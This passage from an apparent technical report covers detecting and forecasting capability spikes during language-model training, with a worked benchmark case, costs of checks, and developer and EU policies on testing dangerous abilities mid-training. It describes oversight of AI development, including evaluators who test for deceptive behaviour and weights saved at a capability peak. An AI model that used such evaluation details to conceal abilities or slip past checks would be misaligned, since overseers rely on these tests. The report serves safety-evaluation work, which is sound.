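Requiring two consecutive evaluations protects against chance but excludes any spike that only one checkpoint caught. Smoothing can also hide these spikes. Li and Sreedhar averaged their scores over three checkpoints before classifying each run, which suited a slow collapse but would cut a one-checkpoint spike to a third of its height. A plan for detecting spikes therefore needs a separate rule for isolated rises, such as testing the weights-only checkpoints around any rise of more than 7 points.

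The plan should also define what counts as losing a capability. Li and Sreedhar defined five possible outcomes beforehand (recovered, displaced, partial, never and unstable) and accepted a verdict only if the model still passed the control items.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

A fixed criterion lets researchers test whether an early internal sign predicts a jump. Howe ran this test for induction heads in two-layer transformers trained on an artificial language. Thirty runs differed only in their seeds. In another 15 runs, the ability could not form, because ten used training text with no repetition and five used a model with only one layer.

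The early sign was the previous-token head, which an induction head relies on. Howe recorded an alarm when the strongest such head in the first layer gave at least 10% of its attention to the preceding token. In all 30 ordinary runs, the alarm came before the model met the copying criterion, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Runs with earlier alarms learned to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

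Howe used half of the seeds to measure how much the number of steps between the alarm and copying varied, then predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. This was right for all 15 remaining seeds. The models acquired copying between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so forecasting that range for every run would also have been right, for anyone who knew it, but using the alarm narrowed the range from 1,750 steps to 300.

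Howe then tested the rule, without changing it further, on settings that had not been used to design it. It was right in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. It gave no false alarms in the six blocked runs that accompanied these tests.

The simple alarm failed in a language designed to defeat it. There, knowing the previous token helped the model predict the next one even without repetition, so previous-token heads formed whether or not the model could learn to copy, and the alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. Howe had also prepared a stricter alarm, which required a previous-token head and some improvement in copying at the same evaluation. It gave no false alarms in those ten runs and a median lead of 1,900 steps in the ordinary runs. Across all 33 blocked runs in the study, the appropriate alarm gave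 no false alarms, which is still compatible with an underlying rate of up to about 9%.

The 975-step lead between the alarm and copying also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. The ratio between the two steps was steadier, with copying appearing at about 1.19 times the alarm step. A forecast that copying would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step was right in all five new runs at another learning rate. But this forecast is much less precise, covering nearly 1,400 steps for an alarm at step 5,500.

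These results apply to one ability in very small models, and researchers already knew which component to watch. For most abilities that matter in practice, nobody knows of an equivalent sign. Large developers also rarely train a model twice, let alone build versions in which an ability cannot form, so they have no way to measure false alarms. Howe checked public checkpoints from three model families and found that the previous-token head came first in each, but one run per setting was not enough to test the forecasts. The method also predicts only when an ability will arrive, not whether the model will keep it.

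### A worked case: 31%, 43%, 33%

Suppose we test a model with 7 billion weights on 1,319 maths problems at three checkpoints. It scores 31% at step 600,000 (checkpoint A), 43% at step 620,000 (B) and 33% at step 640,000 (C). We use greedy decoding and grade only the final number in each answer.

The model solves 409, 567 and 435 problems. The limited number of questions gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even if the scores were independent, their differences would have a standard error of 1.9 points, so the rise is more than six standard errors and the fall more than five. If the saved answers show that 190 problems changed from wrong to right between A and B and 32 changed from right to wrong, the paired standard error of the rise is only 1.1 points.

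Ordinary variation between checkpoints could still explain the rise. If earlier scores on a flat stretch had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a run of 100 checkpoints would have only about a 5% chance of containing a rise above 7 points, so noise would be unlikely to explain a 12-point rise. If the standard deviation were 4 points, a 12-point rise somewhere in the run would be unremarkable.

Exact-match scoring may have enlarged the change, since on ten-token answers these scores would correspond to per-token accuracies of 88.9%, 91.9% and 89.5%. But that would not explain why accuracy fell again. The remaining explanations leave different traces:

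**Leaked questions.** The twin benchmark stays flat, at 29%, 30% and 29%, and a search of the training data used between A and B finds test questions. To explain the whole rise, at least 17% of the test, or about 230 questions, must have leaked, because the model could already solve 31% of the leaked questions. The speed of the fall also fits a leak, since OLMo-7B forgot leaked questions in experiments by Bordt and colleagues at an average rate that would shrink a 12-point gain at B to 2.4 points by C.

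**A change in the learning rate.** According to the log, the developer lowered the rate shortly before B to check progress, then raised it again. The twin follows the original, scoring 29% at A, 41% at B and 31% at C. After equal cooling, all three checkpoints score about 43%, so the model had the ability throughout and jitter hid it at A and C.

The spike at B is a format effect. The grader accepts a number only after the words "The answer is", and the model used that phrase regularly only at B. Regrading the saved answers to accept the correct final number in any wording gives scores of 43%, 44% and 43%. Comparing the run with its twin would not reveal this, because the twin uses the same format and its score also rises and falls.

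**A real but transient ability.** The twin scores 29% at A, 40% at B and 30% at C, and regrading makes no difference. The learning rate was constant, and the data contains neither test questions nor an unusual amount of mathematics. After equal cooling, B still scores highest, at 45%, compared with 34% for A and 36% for C.

A spike can have more than one cause. If the score on the twin rose by 6 points while the score on the original rose by 12, about half of the gain would have carried over to new problems. A partial leak combined with practice on similar problems could produce that result, so the data search would still be worthwhile.

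### The checks in order of cost

Testing a checkpoint takes little compute compared with training. Suppose each problem uses 1,300 tokens, including the worked examples in the prompt, and each training step uses 4 million. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model, so testing three checkpoints takes less than half the arithmetic of one training step, although generating text uses the hardware less efficiently. Cooling three branches for 2,000 steps each takes 6,000 training steps.

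| Check | Extra cost | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare saved answers and measure the wobble | Almost none | Rise is within the usual range | Noise |
| Regrade saved answers | Almost none | About 43% at A, B and C | Format effect |
| Read the training log | Almost none | Rate was low only at B | Suspect the learning rate, then cool all three |
| Test the twin benchmark | Less than one training step | Twin stays near 29% | Suspect a leak, then search the data |
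| Search the training data | Data processing, no training | At least 230 test questions | A leak could explain the whole rise |
| Cool A, B and C equally | Thousands of training steps | All score about 43% | The learning rate hid the ability |
| Patch attention patterns from B into C | Little computing, much expert work | C solves the problems again | C had lost the attention patterns, but the rest still worked |
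| Repeat training from A with reordered data | Up to 40,000 training steps | Spike returns | The order of the data did not cause it |

Researchers can stop early if one result explains the whole rise and fall. Only the last two checks in the table look for a cause inside the model or test whether the spike recurs, and a negative result from either is weak evidence.

### Testing for dangerous abilities during training

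A developer choosing a training recipe can ignore a spike that nobody can explain. Ignoring one is riskier in a test for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws, because someone could use or steal the weights saved at the peak even if the final model scores low.

A test during training may show an ability that the final model lacks, as happened with the pronoun rule in Li and Sreedhar. It may also miss an ability that appears later, or one that returns after fine-tuning, as some of the advantage from leaked questions did after post-training. If an ability appears at one checkpoint and then disappears, the developer should briefly fine-tune the final model on similar tasks before concluding that the ability is gone.

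Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes one way to handle such differences. Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, some without safeguards. Some did better on biological and chemical weapons tests, others on cyber or autonomy tests. Anthropic used the scores of all the snapshots in its assessment, and for many dangerous abilities it reported the highest. This is a cautious choice, since the best of five equally capable snapshots would score about 1.2 standard deviations above their true level on average. Reporting the highest score would also count a spike in full if one of the snapshots was taken during it.

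OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches a "Critical" threshold at that stage, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, internal evaluations suggested that the upcoming Astra model might have reached this threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold to do smaller-scale training and evaluations first, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The hold was also a response to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face.

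OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluations at each stage, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a looser commitment to testing during development, saying only that risk assessment "may take place" then. It treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound, which is sensible because the model might do better with other prompts or tools.

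Outside evaluators have usually seen less of the training process. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes that leading developers committed in September 2026 to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, but warns that much depends on how they carry this out.

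### What regulators require

The European Union has the most specific rules on testing during training. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must run "lighter-touch model evaluations", such as automated tests, at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can base these points on criteria such as time, training compute or stage of development, but must justify their choice. Signatories must widen the assessment if the results give cause for concern, and must do a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market.

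*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers may follow the Code or show compliance in another way, and that the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Each developer chooses its own trigger points, and detecting a short spike depends on how far apart they are. Two developers could both comply even if one tested ten times as often as the other.

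The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with independent evaluators. The pledge signalled that the government would not regulate for now, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor for each checkpoint they want to use. They would then have to wait a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first, before using that checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait,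 so a single spike could trigger it. A stricter version would also stop training during the wait, but annawang rejects it partly because it would encourage developers to pull out fewer checkpoints for testing.
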